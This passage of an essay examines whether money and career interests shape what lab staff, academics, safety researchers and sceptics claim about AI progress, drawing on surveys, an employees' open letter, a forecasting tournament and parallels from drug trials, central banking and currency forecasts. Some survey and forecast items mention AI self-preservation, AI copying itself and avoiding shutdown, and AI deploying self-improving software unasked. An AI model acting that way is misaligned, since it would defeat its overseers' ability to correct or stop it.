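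These weaknesses mostly affect the size of the divide. The participants' descriptions of their own workplaces don't depend on how they were classified, and people on both sides described the same contrast.

### Why LEAP found almost no divide

In the same year, LEAP found little difference between the forecasts of computer scientists and those of industry professionals. Both results could be right, because the two projects asked different people different questions.

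In LEAP's wave on AI research, the panel forecast quantities that outsiders will be able to check. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these were the best score on a hard coding benchmark, the share of new hires at big technology companies with a year's experience or less, the value of AI companies per employee, and the capacity of very large data centres. None of these forecasts is about whether AI will take over AI research. The institute also noted that panellists who agreed on the direction of AI's effects often had very different reasons.

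*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop in July 2025 for people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Those with strong views formed two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to extremely advanced AI and the other expecting a plateau. Both could explain the same facts. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side blamed limited intelligence and the other blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. Two such people could forecast the same benchmark score for next year and still disagree completely about what it would lead to.

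The samples also differed. Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier labs, whereas at most 20 of LEAP's 339 experts did, and LEAP grouped them with other industry professionals. Interviewees from other companies and nonprofits mostly expected major obstacles, so their views were closer to the academics'. If Field had grouped these interviewees with the lab staff, he would have found a smaller divide.

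Sorting interview answers into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles" can make small disagreements look large. A researcher who thinks there is a 55 percent chance that current methods will be enough may end up in the first category, and one who says 45 percent in the second. Numerical forecasts would show how close these views are. They also require people to commit to a date and a definition, which an interviewee can avoid.

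In a small pilot survey, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked one possible numerical version of the interview question. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured the advance in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

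The forecasters then had to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, so most of the gap disappeared. This result is more hopeful than the view of Toner and colleagues, who doubted that new data would settle the argument. But the pilot had only 18 participants, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR didn't compare people by employer. Nobody has yet asked large groups of lab staff and academics a question like this.

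### A joint paper from labs and universities

A year after the interviews, people from AI labs and universities co-wrote a paper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has 22 authors. Thirteen list a university, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Eric Horvitz is at Microsoft, and most of the others work at policy institutes and nonprofits.

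They agree that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They are more cautious about what follows, writing that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion could happen, but that some of that evidence is mixed or indirect.

The main calculation in their case leaves much unsettled. Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, but each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. The ratio of these two effects is *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

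Using the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. But for two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The calculation also does not account for possible shortages of computing power or data.

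The paper does not settle whether AI can replace human originality, the question that most divided the interviewees. Sceptics had argued that it could not. Chan and colleagues take a position that both a sceptical academic and a confident lab scientist could accept. They list hard-to-automate tasks as one of four frictions that could slow an explosion, but acknowledge a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would matter.

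The university authors are not typical academics either. Seven of the thirteen, including Hinton and Bengio, had already co-written a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. Their names show that respected academics share the labs' concern, but people could already see that in 2024.

Some academics still raise the objection from the interviews. The Information reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told a major machine-learning conference in July 2026 that AI lacks the creativity to make major breakthroughs in AI research. His audience was worried that AI would take their jobs, which suggests that the confident view had spread well beyond the labs.

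### The employees' letter

Many lab employees have publicly expressed concern by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

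The letter's signers are a far larger group than any survey of lab staff has reached, but we learn less from a signature than from a survey answer. The letter contains no date or probability. Its main factual claim is that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and an employee could accept that while disagreeing with the companies. It then refers to a "real risk" that progress will outrun human understanding and control, which someone could endorse whether they put that risk at 2 percent or 80 percent.

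The vagueness was probably deliberate. The blogger Zvi, who supported the letter, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that stronger wording would have lost signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter understated the danger to attract signers.

The personal comments from some signatories confirm that their views varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that the world must slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but wanted a plan in case it was. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study, said that many had probably signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness".

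Most lab employees didn't sign. According to a rough count that Zvi reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind division. The staff numbers presumably include many non-researchers, so the share among researchers may be higher. The 96 percent who didn't sign may have disagreed, been indifferent or cautious, or never seen the letter.

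Anthropic and Google are both frontier labs, so the gap between them suggests that a category like "lab staff" hides real differences, though these may not be differences in belief. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of those two companies who signed were therefore agreeing in public with their employer. They may have been sincere, but signing took less courage than a protest would have, and an outsider can't tell whether they signed out of conviction or loyalty.

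Only people at AI companies could sign, so the letter can't show whether lab staff are more worried than academics. It also isn't independent of the September paper, because Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song signed both. The paper lists Song at the University of California, Berkeley, while the letter lists her as a vice president at Meta.

A few comments support the interviewees who credited daily exposure. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace "a shock", and Stephanie Chan said that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. Both work at Google. People who joined a lab already expecting such rapid progress wouldn't be surprised by it, so sorting can't fully explain Rahtz's and Chan's views.

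Signatures don't show whether people relied on private evidence, but Clark is one of the few signatories who have explained the basis for their view. In May 2026, he concluded in *Import AI 455* that all the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of building today's AI systems. He wrote that he relied mainly on public information, meaning published papers and the labs' released products. Academics could therefore check his reasoning against the same papers.

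## Safety-funded researchers and sceptics compared

Safety-funded researchers sell no AI, but they share the worries of the lab employees who signed the open letter. They depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, so an outsider might expect them to sound alarmed. An alarmed researcher may think human-level AI will arrive sooner than her colleagues do, or she may agree with them about the date and expect worse consequences. Only the first would mean that safety funding predicts what people say about AI progress.

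The evidence is thin, but people who worry about AI and those unworried by it seem to expect similar skills from AI over the next few years. They disagree much more about the effects of those skills, including how fast AI will change the world.

### Effective Altruists on the LEAP panel

LEAP has no category for safety-funded researchers. The closest is a tag for ties to Effective Altruism, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* defines broadly. The tag covers people who publicly endorse the movement or describe themselves as close to it, and people who have ever had funding ties to it, either personally or through their employer. It also covers anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or other catastrophic risks, regardless of who pays them.

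The researchers meant this as an upper bound, and it mixes people who depend on safety donors with people who merely agree with them. A professor who studies AI safety on a government grant would get the tag, and an economist whose think tank once took money for malaria work might too.

The tagged group made up 14 percent of invitees but 28 percent of respondents, so its members took part at about 2.4 times the rate of everyone else. Reweighting cut the group's share to 12 percent and barely changed the panel's overall forecasts.

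Reweighting is a weak test of whether these panellists forecast like everyone else. Suppose they expect faster progress than the others by half a standard deviation, which is a fairly large gap. Cutting their share by 16 percentage points would lower the panel's average by only 0.16 × 0.5, or 0.08 standard deviations. The same reweighting also added 8 points to the share of staff from top AI labs. If lab staff expect faster progress by the same amount, that would raise the average again by 0.04. So the result makes a huge gap unlikely but does not rule out a substantial one. Comparing the tagged panellists' forecasts directly with the others' would be a much stronger test.

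Funding from Open Philanthropy and a second donor, Craig Falls, didn't lead LEAP's panel to make alarming forecasts, since the median panellist expected much slower progress than the lab leaders do. If Open Philanthropy had any influence, it was more likely through recruitment, because people who already know an institute's backers may be more willing to accept its invitation.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

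*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) For this survey, which predates his interviews with lab staff and academics, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied. The 111 respondents included 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship, a Cambridge programme that also paid for the survey.

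Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of them bear on progress or risk most directly:

| Statement | Subject | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | Progress | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
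| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | Progress and risk | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | Risk | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Risk | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | Risk | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | Risk | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

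The safety researchers differ from the other groups on both subjects. Their gap with the academics is about one standard deviation on each of the first two statements. On the four statements purely about risk, the gap ranges from 0.35 standard deviations, for self-preservation, to 1.4, for whether people overstate the danger. Academics and industry staff differ by a quarter of a point or less on the first two statements, which fits LEAP's finding that broad professional categories have similar views.

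These averages apparently come from only seven of the ten safety researchers, since every average is a multiple of one-seventh (3.57 is 25/7 and 1.86 is 13/7). With so few people, the gap has a standard error of about 0.4 standard deviations, and the true gap on progress could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. The seven also mostly attended the same fellowship, so they can't represent everyone who lives on safety grants.

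Neither of the first two statements is a timeline. Someone can believe that existing methods will eventually produce AGI but expect it to take forty years, or expect AGI in thirty years and think that is soon enough to worry about. Field did ask about timing, but the question was when humanity *should* build AGI, so the answers are preferences rather than forecasts. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while 36 percent of industry staff wanted to go as fast as possible.

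The preferences allow a rough check for wishful thinking. If people predicted what they wanted, those who want AGI quickly should be less likely to call it far away. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. But the wording makes the check less reliable, since an enthusiast may think AGI is near and also that it isn't worth worrying about.

Field attributes the split over risk to differences in knowledge. Respondents who hadn't heard of ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation, were less worried. The link is weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the idea and thinking that people overstate the risks. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly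 assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of which were warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether arguments can change minds more thoroughly than a five-minute text can. In April and May 2023, it paid 22 people to argue for eight weeks about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

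The study had 22 participants, half of them "concerned" and half "sceptics". The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, came from a tournament the year before, where they had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to put that chance above 10 percent. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research organisations.

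The groups exchanged arguments on a forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well.

Their forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median chance of catastrophe went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the new attention AI risk was getting from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the earlier tournament's four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing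 good arguments, also left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before.

The persistence of the gap is evidence against the idea that either side had simply missed an argument. It is weaker evidence about the influence of money. The same grant paid both groups by the hour, and the sceptics didn't move towards the donor's concerns, but two months of hourly pay is a much smaller incentive than a career.

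Participants were chosen because they disagreed about catastrophe, so the size of the gap between them on that question is not evidence about funding. They were not chosen for their views on coding or economic growth, so their answers on those topics are more informative.

### What the two groups expected

Participants forecast 37 possible events, nearly all of them by 2030. These are the median probabilities for eight of them:

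| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% |
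| The computing power needed for top results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% |

The sceptics expected slightly more progress in coding and mathematics than the concerned group did. But the concerned group's probabilities that AI would speed up its own development were at least five times as high as the sceptics'. METR's later pilot survey found a similar pattern between AI forecasting experts and superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about dangerous behaviour and government action.

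Ordinary progress also had little effect on the sceptics' fears. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent whether or not AI learned to write reliable code. So an outsider who knew that someone worked on AI safety in 2023 could have inferred almost nothing about their coding forecast, but a great deal about how much that forecast mattered to them.

The researchers looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups together by 2030. The best question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. They illustrated its effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned). Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent. Yael would go up to 30.5 percent if testers find these abilities and down to 19.4 percent if they don't, while Blake would stay close to 0.2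 percent either way.

The pair's combined probability that testers will find the abilities was about 22 percent. Their expected gap afterwards is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points. The best question would remove about one point of disagreement, or roughly 5 percent.

The groups would probably move further apart if they learned whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their own estimates of the risk. If the researchers had, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts. Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Professional circles can therefore predict beliefs even when nobody is paid to hold them, since people update on the judgment of colleagues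 they trust.

Over longer periods the groups did disagree about speed. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year up to 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. Every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. The groups gave similar answers when asked whether AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 percent for the concerned group and 90 percent for the sceptics. But those answers could hide a disagreement about timing, because someone expecting this in 2040 and someone expecting it in 2080 could give the same probability.

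The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought some important tasks would keep needing people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

The two groups' estimates of the risk were closer over a very long period. The concerned group saw a 35 percent chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI before 2100, and the sceptics 7.6 percent. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. Part of their disagreement is therefore about when the danger will come.

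These medians are all rough because each side had 11 people, and they date from 2023. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, when the groups' accuracy can be compared. Rosenberg and Karger have since helped launch LEAP, which is much larger, but its questions are mostly about progress and adoption rather than catastrophe.

### Why nobody has measured industry sceptics

Most of the sceptics in the 2023 project were forecasters rather than AI specialists. They strongly expected AI to become powerful but doubted that it would kill everyone. Industry sceptics who appear in the news, such as Yann LeCun, doubt the progress itself. Neither LEAP's four categories nor Field's three main ones include a separate category for these sceptics, so either survey would count a sceptical executive as industry, along with the people building AI systems.

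Lab staff and safety-funded researchers are defined by their source of income, so a survey can ask what they believe, but industry sceptics are defined by their belief. Recruiting people for that belief would guarantee slow forecasts, just as the 2023 project guaranteed a gap on extinction. To learn whether affiliation matters, researchers would have to sample by position, for example by inviting all the senior scientists at companies that are betting against large language models, and then count the sceptics among them.

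Sceptics of LeCun's kind may also be too rare in industry for an ordinary survey to find. If they made up one in twenty industry experts, LEAP's 76 industry respondents would include about four. Sceptics may be less inclined to answer surveys about AI's dangers, as Field acknowledges.

The closest available figures are for the industry staff in Field's survey, 14 of whom seem to have rated the statements. They were the least convinced that existing methods can produce AGI, but only slightly less convinced than academics. One respondent wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI. Field did not give that person's job, so the comment could have come from any of the groups.

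Public statements rarely contain a date or probability to compare with a survey median. Field cites LeCun as putting the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, but that estimate concerns risk and is compatible with almost any timeline. Public sceptics may also have businesses or reputations to protect, and journalists quote the most confident sceptics.

Sceptics who become convinced also leave the group, so those who remain will always look unmoved by the evidence, however many former sceptics it has persuaded.

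## The case that money and career interests shape claims

Many public sceptics have commercial interests, and several of them suspect that people who warn about AI do too. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called AI companies "irresponsible" for predicting catastrophe and said they must have hidden motives, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the AI industry, and demand for AI has made it the most valuable company in the world, so the same suspicion applies to Huang.

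Researchers have measured a link between who employs or funds experts and what those experts report in medicine and economics, even though data in those fields can contradict a convenient answer much sooner than in AI forecasting. If money and career concerns do shape claims, the effect should be worse in AI forecasting, where the rewards are large and mistakes take years to show.

### What each group stands to gain

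Lab leaders gain the most from predicting early dates for advanced AI. They raise money from investors who hope to profit from future progress, and they compete for researchers who want to work where it happens. Their staff often own shares too, but a single employee gains much less from an optimistic statement. If an engineer with $2 million of shares gives an interview that raises the company's value by a thousandth of one percent, she gains $20. If a founder with $5 billion of shares gives a speech that raises it by 1 percent, he gains $50 million. The engineer may still care what her colleagues and managers think of her, but self-interest should distort executives' public statements most. That would help explain why lab leaders name dates around 2030 while LEAP's industry respondents answer much like its other respondents.

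Chip sellers gain when customers believe that AI is advancing fast and when no government slows them down. Those interests would lead one to expect Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to make large claims about AI's abilities and play down its dangers, and he does both. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that "AGI has arrived", a claim he had made before, according to Shultz (2026) in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*. Later that month he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Nvidia had also just paid $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models that anyone can download, so it would lose if governments restricted such models.

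Huang gives reasons for his view. He considers safety a legitimate concern but mainly an engineering problem, and he thinks companies should spend more on it and that existing law can hold them to account. He also worries that frightening forecasts will put young people off going to college. In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) reports that he dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of societal collapse as "not grounded on science". Hinton partly agrees and has called such estimates a "wild guess". But Huang's estimate of zero has no research behind it either. His interests would explain why he asks for evidence for Hinton's number and not for his own.

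Founders who back a rival method gain if today's leading method stalls. Yann LeCun argues that large language models, which learn mostly from text, can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world and can't plan well. He now runs a company trying to build systems that can do both, and investors will value it more highly if they think he is right. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate an espionage campaign, LeCun told a US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies bending their industry's rules to suit themselves. LeCun was still at Meta, which had built its AI strategy on models that anyone could download, and he thought the scare would lead to rules against such models.

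But LeCun's scepticism about language models was awkward for Meta, which was spending billions of dollars on them, and he held that view before he had a company to gain from it. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, should also want investors to believe that automation is close. Yet in April 2025, the month it launched, two of its founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an interview that he titled "AGI is still 30 years away". Their claims about risk do suit their business. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who think their work will destroy the world, and complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument they can respond to.

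Investors in start-ups gain from light regulation, since a small company can't spread the cost of compliance as widely as a large one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. His firm invests in start-ups, so he has a financial interest in this claim, though it could still be true.

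Most academics can't afford to train a frontier model, so their research matters more if progress depends on new ideas than if it depends mainly on computing power. That gives them a career reason to expect obstacles that only new ideas can remove. Grants may give them a reason to expect faster progress, because a professor who applies for money to study AI's effects on society has a stronger case if those effects are near.

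Nonprofits that depend on worried donors gain if the danger from AI seems serious and close. Greenwood (2026) satirises this in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. She imagines a world in which almost all the money for drone safety goes to bloggers and new graduates who expect superintelligent dogs to fly drones into people, while experienced aviation engineers get none. Her complaint is partly that donors choose people who already agree with them, since the bloggers believed in the dogs before anyone paid them. But an organisation that depends on these donors would also lose money if it announced that the danger was forty years off.

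### Opposite incentives inside one company

An AI company talks to investors, regulators and customers, and a claim that helps it with one audience may hurt it with another. Bold claims help it raise money, but overly bold ones set people up for disappointment. In early January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. About two weeks later, as rumours spread of an imminent breakthrough, he told his followers on X to cut their expectations "100x", because OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month.

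Modest claims can also keep regulators away. A company that says AI is already transforming its own research invites questions about whether anyone controls the process. METR judged in November 2026 that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Whatever the reason for the understatement, an outsider who assumed that labs always exaggerate would have adjusted the report's claim in the wrong direction.

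Alarming claims could benefit a lab by leading to rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down drew this sort of suspicion from several critics. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence was concentrating the industry in fewer hands. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the press was giving doomsday attention that should have gone to the collapse of ordinary regulators.

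Sometimes a contract gives a company a financial interest in a particular claim about AI progress. Under their original agreement, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. In February 2025, while the clause was still in force, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test was much faster economic growth. That may be a sensible standard, but it also served Microsoft's interest under the contract.

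### Why the direction has to come first

Someone who knows these incentives can use them to explain anything a lab leader says about AI. They can say he is courting investors if he predicts advanced AI soon, calming regulators if he predicts it later, and seeking rules that hurt his rivals if he warns of disaster.

Critics of the labs disagree about which rules the labs want. Sacks thinks Anthropic is behind too many new laws, while Huang thinks the companies issuing warnings are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". It is also unclear who would gain from a slowdown. It might preserve the leaders' advantage, as Josh Marshall argued, or give the laggards time to catch up. When Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, said people should believe those companies' warnings, a cynic could have claimed he wanted either to protect a lead or to catch up.

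Suppose a critic predicts in advance, with 80 percent confidence, that lab staff will name earlier dates than academics with similar training. Someone who thinks employers make no difference would give that result a 50 percent chance. If the prediction comes true, the odds that the critic is right are multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If it fails, they are multiplied by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A critic who would have accepted either result as support was in effect giving each a 50 percent chance too, so neither result would change the odds.

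A fair version of the interest explanation would have to commit itself to something like this:

| Group | Direction that interest predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lab executives | Public dates earlier than their own staff's anonymous ones | Public dates far earlier than LEAP's median; no published figures for staff |
| Chip sellers | Fast progress, low risk | Huang fits |
| Founders of rival methods | Slow progress with current methods | LeCun fits, but held the view earlier |
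| Academics | Slower progress than similar lab staff expect | Interviews fit; LEAP shows little difference between computer scientists and industry |
| Safety-funded researchers | Fast progress, high risk | Similar coding forecasts to sceptics' in 2023, but much earlier dates for AI taking over from humans |

These predictions came after most of the evidence was available, so their agreement with it is weaker support than it seems. Four of them also don't help distinguish the influence of interests from that of private evidence or sorting. Comparing what executives say on stage with what their staff say anonymously is more useful, but a difference could reflect executives knowing more about the company's plans.

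### Drug trials

Researchers in other fields have had the same difficulty, and those in medicine have been trying to measure the effect the longest. In 2017 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. It reviewed 75 papers that had compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who sponsored them. The reviewers knew which direction of bias to test for, because a manufacturer gains if its product works.

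Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the independent studies had favourable results, about 64 percent of the industry ones would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

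The industry studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, including how they assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers decided that industry sponsorship produces a bias that the usual checks can't detect. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways this bias could arise, such as the choice of question, the selective reporting of results and the "spin" in the conclusions. A lab executive has the same options, and can report only true benchmark scores while choosing which benchmarks to talk about.

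Industry studies might also do well because a manufacturer knows a lot about its drug before it pays for a large trial, and it may pay mainly for trials that it expects to succeed. Private evidence could therefore explain some of the difference. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain that way, because anyone who reads the paper can see both.

### Central bankers and bond-buying

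After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to lower interest rates and revive their economies, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). Their own economists then did some of the research on whether it had worked. In *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2020) collected 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area. The studies had 116 authors, about 60 percent of them central bankers.

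On average, the studies found that buying bonds worth 1 percent of a country's annual output raised output by 0.24 percent at the peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported an effect about 0.15 percentage points larger than papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country, the number of authors and their experience. That implies averages of roughly 0.30 percent for central bankers and 0.15 percent for academics. All of the central bankers' papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academics' papers did. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their summaries.

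Fabo and colleagues also found that, among central bankers whose job titles changed or came up for an update within five years, those who had reported larger effects on output had better career outcomes. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about half a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist. The sample was only 33 cases, and the link disappeared when the researchers included people without a career update. They found no such link for estimates of inflation. The link for output was stronger for senior staff. Teams with more senior authors also differed more from academics, though not always significantly. If AI companies work the same way, we would expect executives to slant their claims more than junior engineers do.

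The most interesting evidence comes from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, whose leaders had publicly opposed bond-buying. Its researchers therefore had the opposite incentive from colleagues elsewhere, and their studies found smaller effects on output than academics' studies did. The result is statistically weak, but the AI debate needs tests like this one, where the employer's interest is public and the reverse of the usual one. If central bankers simply understood the policy better than academics, the Bundesbank's economists should have been more optimistic than academics too. The pattern could also arise if economists who doubted the policy preferred to work at the Bundesbank, but Fabo and colleagues had no direct evidence on that.

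Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek disputed the main finding. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and the 54 studies included their own work. In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023), they pointed out that a few central bank papers with very large estimates strongly influenced the averages. When they used statistical methods that give such outliers less weight, the unadjusted gap in peak output effects shrank from 0.16 points to between 0.02 and 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The findings about positive language and promotions still held.

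In a reply, *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, Fabo and colleagues examined the outliers and saw no reason to play them down, since most were influential papers in respectable journals. Both sides may be right, because the typical central banker may have differed little from the typical academic while a few influential ones differed a lot. The AI evidence is similar. LEAP's medians are close together, but a handful of lab leaders are far from all of them. Comparing medians misses those leaders, while news coverage is mostly about them.

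### Exporters and the yen

The economist Takatoshi Ito studied a cleaner case in the working paper *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (1988). In the 1980s the Japan Center for International Finance phoned 44 companies twice a month and asked where the yen would stand against the dollar in one, three and six months. Nine were exporters, who profit when the yen is weak, and five were importers, who profit when it is strong. The rest were banks, brokers, insurers and trading companies. Ito analysed 51 rounds of answers from May 1985 to June 1987, when the yen rose sharply.

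| Average rise in the yen | Over one month | Over three months | Over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters' forecast | 0.8% | 0.1% | −1.8% |
| All 44 companies' forecast | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Importers' forecast | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| What happened | 2.1% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

In a study published in the *American Economic Review*, Ito (1990) found that exporters expected a weaker yen than importers did at every forecast horizon. The gap grew from about 1.2 percentage points at one month to 2.3 at six. Ito described these as "wishful expectations".

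Private evidence is an unlikely explanation here because, as Ito noted, the important news in currency markets is mostly common knowledge. Sorting is also unlikely, since hardly anyone becomes a car exporter because of a view about next month's exchange rate. The survey's average went to the press, but Ito doubted that companies were using it to manipulate the market. The list of participants was secret, one company in 44 could hardly move the average, and traders would have learned to ignore a survey full of lies. He suggested that respondents may have come to believe the optimistic exchange rates that their companies used internally to encourage sales staff. Their forecasts may therefore have been sincere but biased in the direction that suited them.

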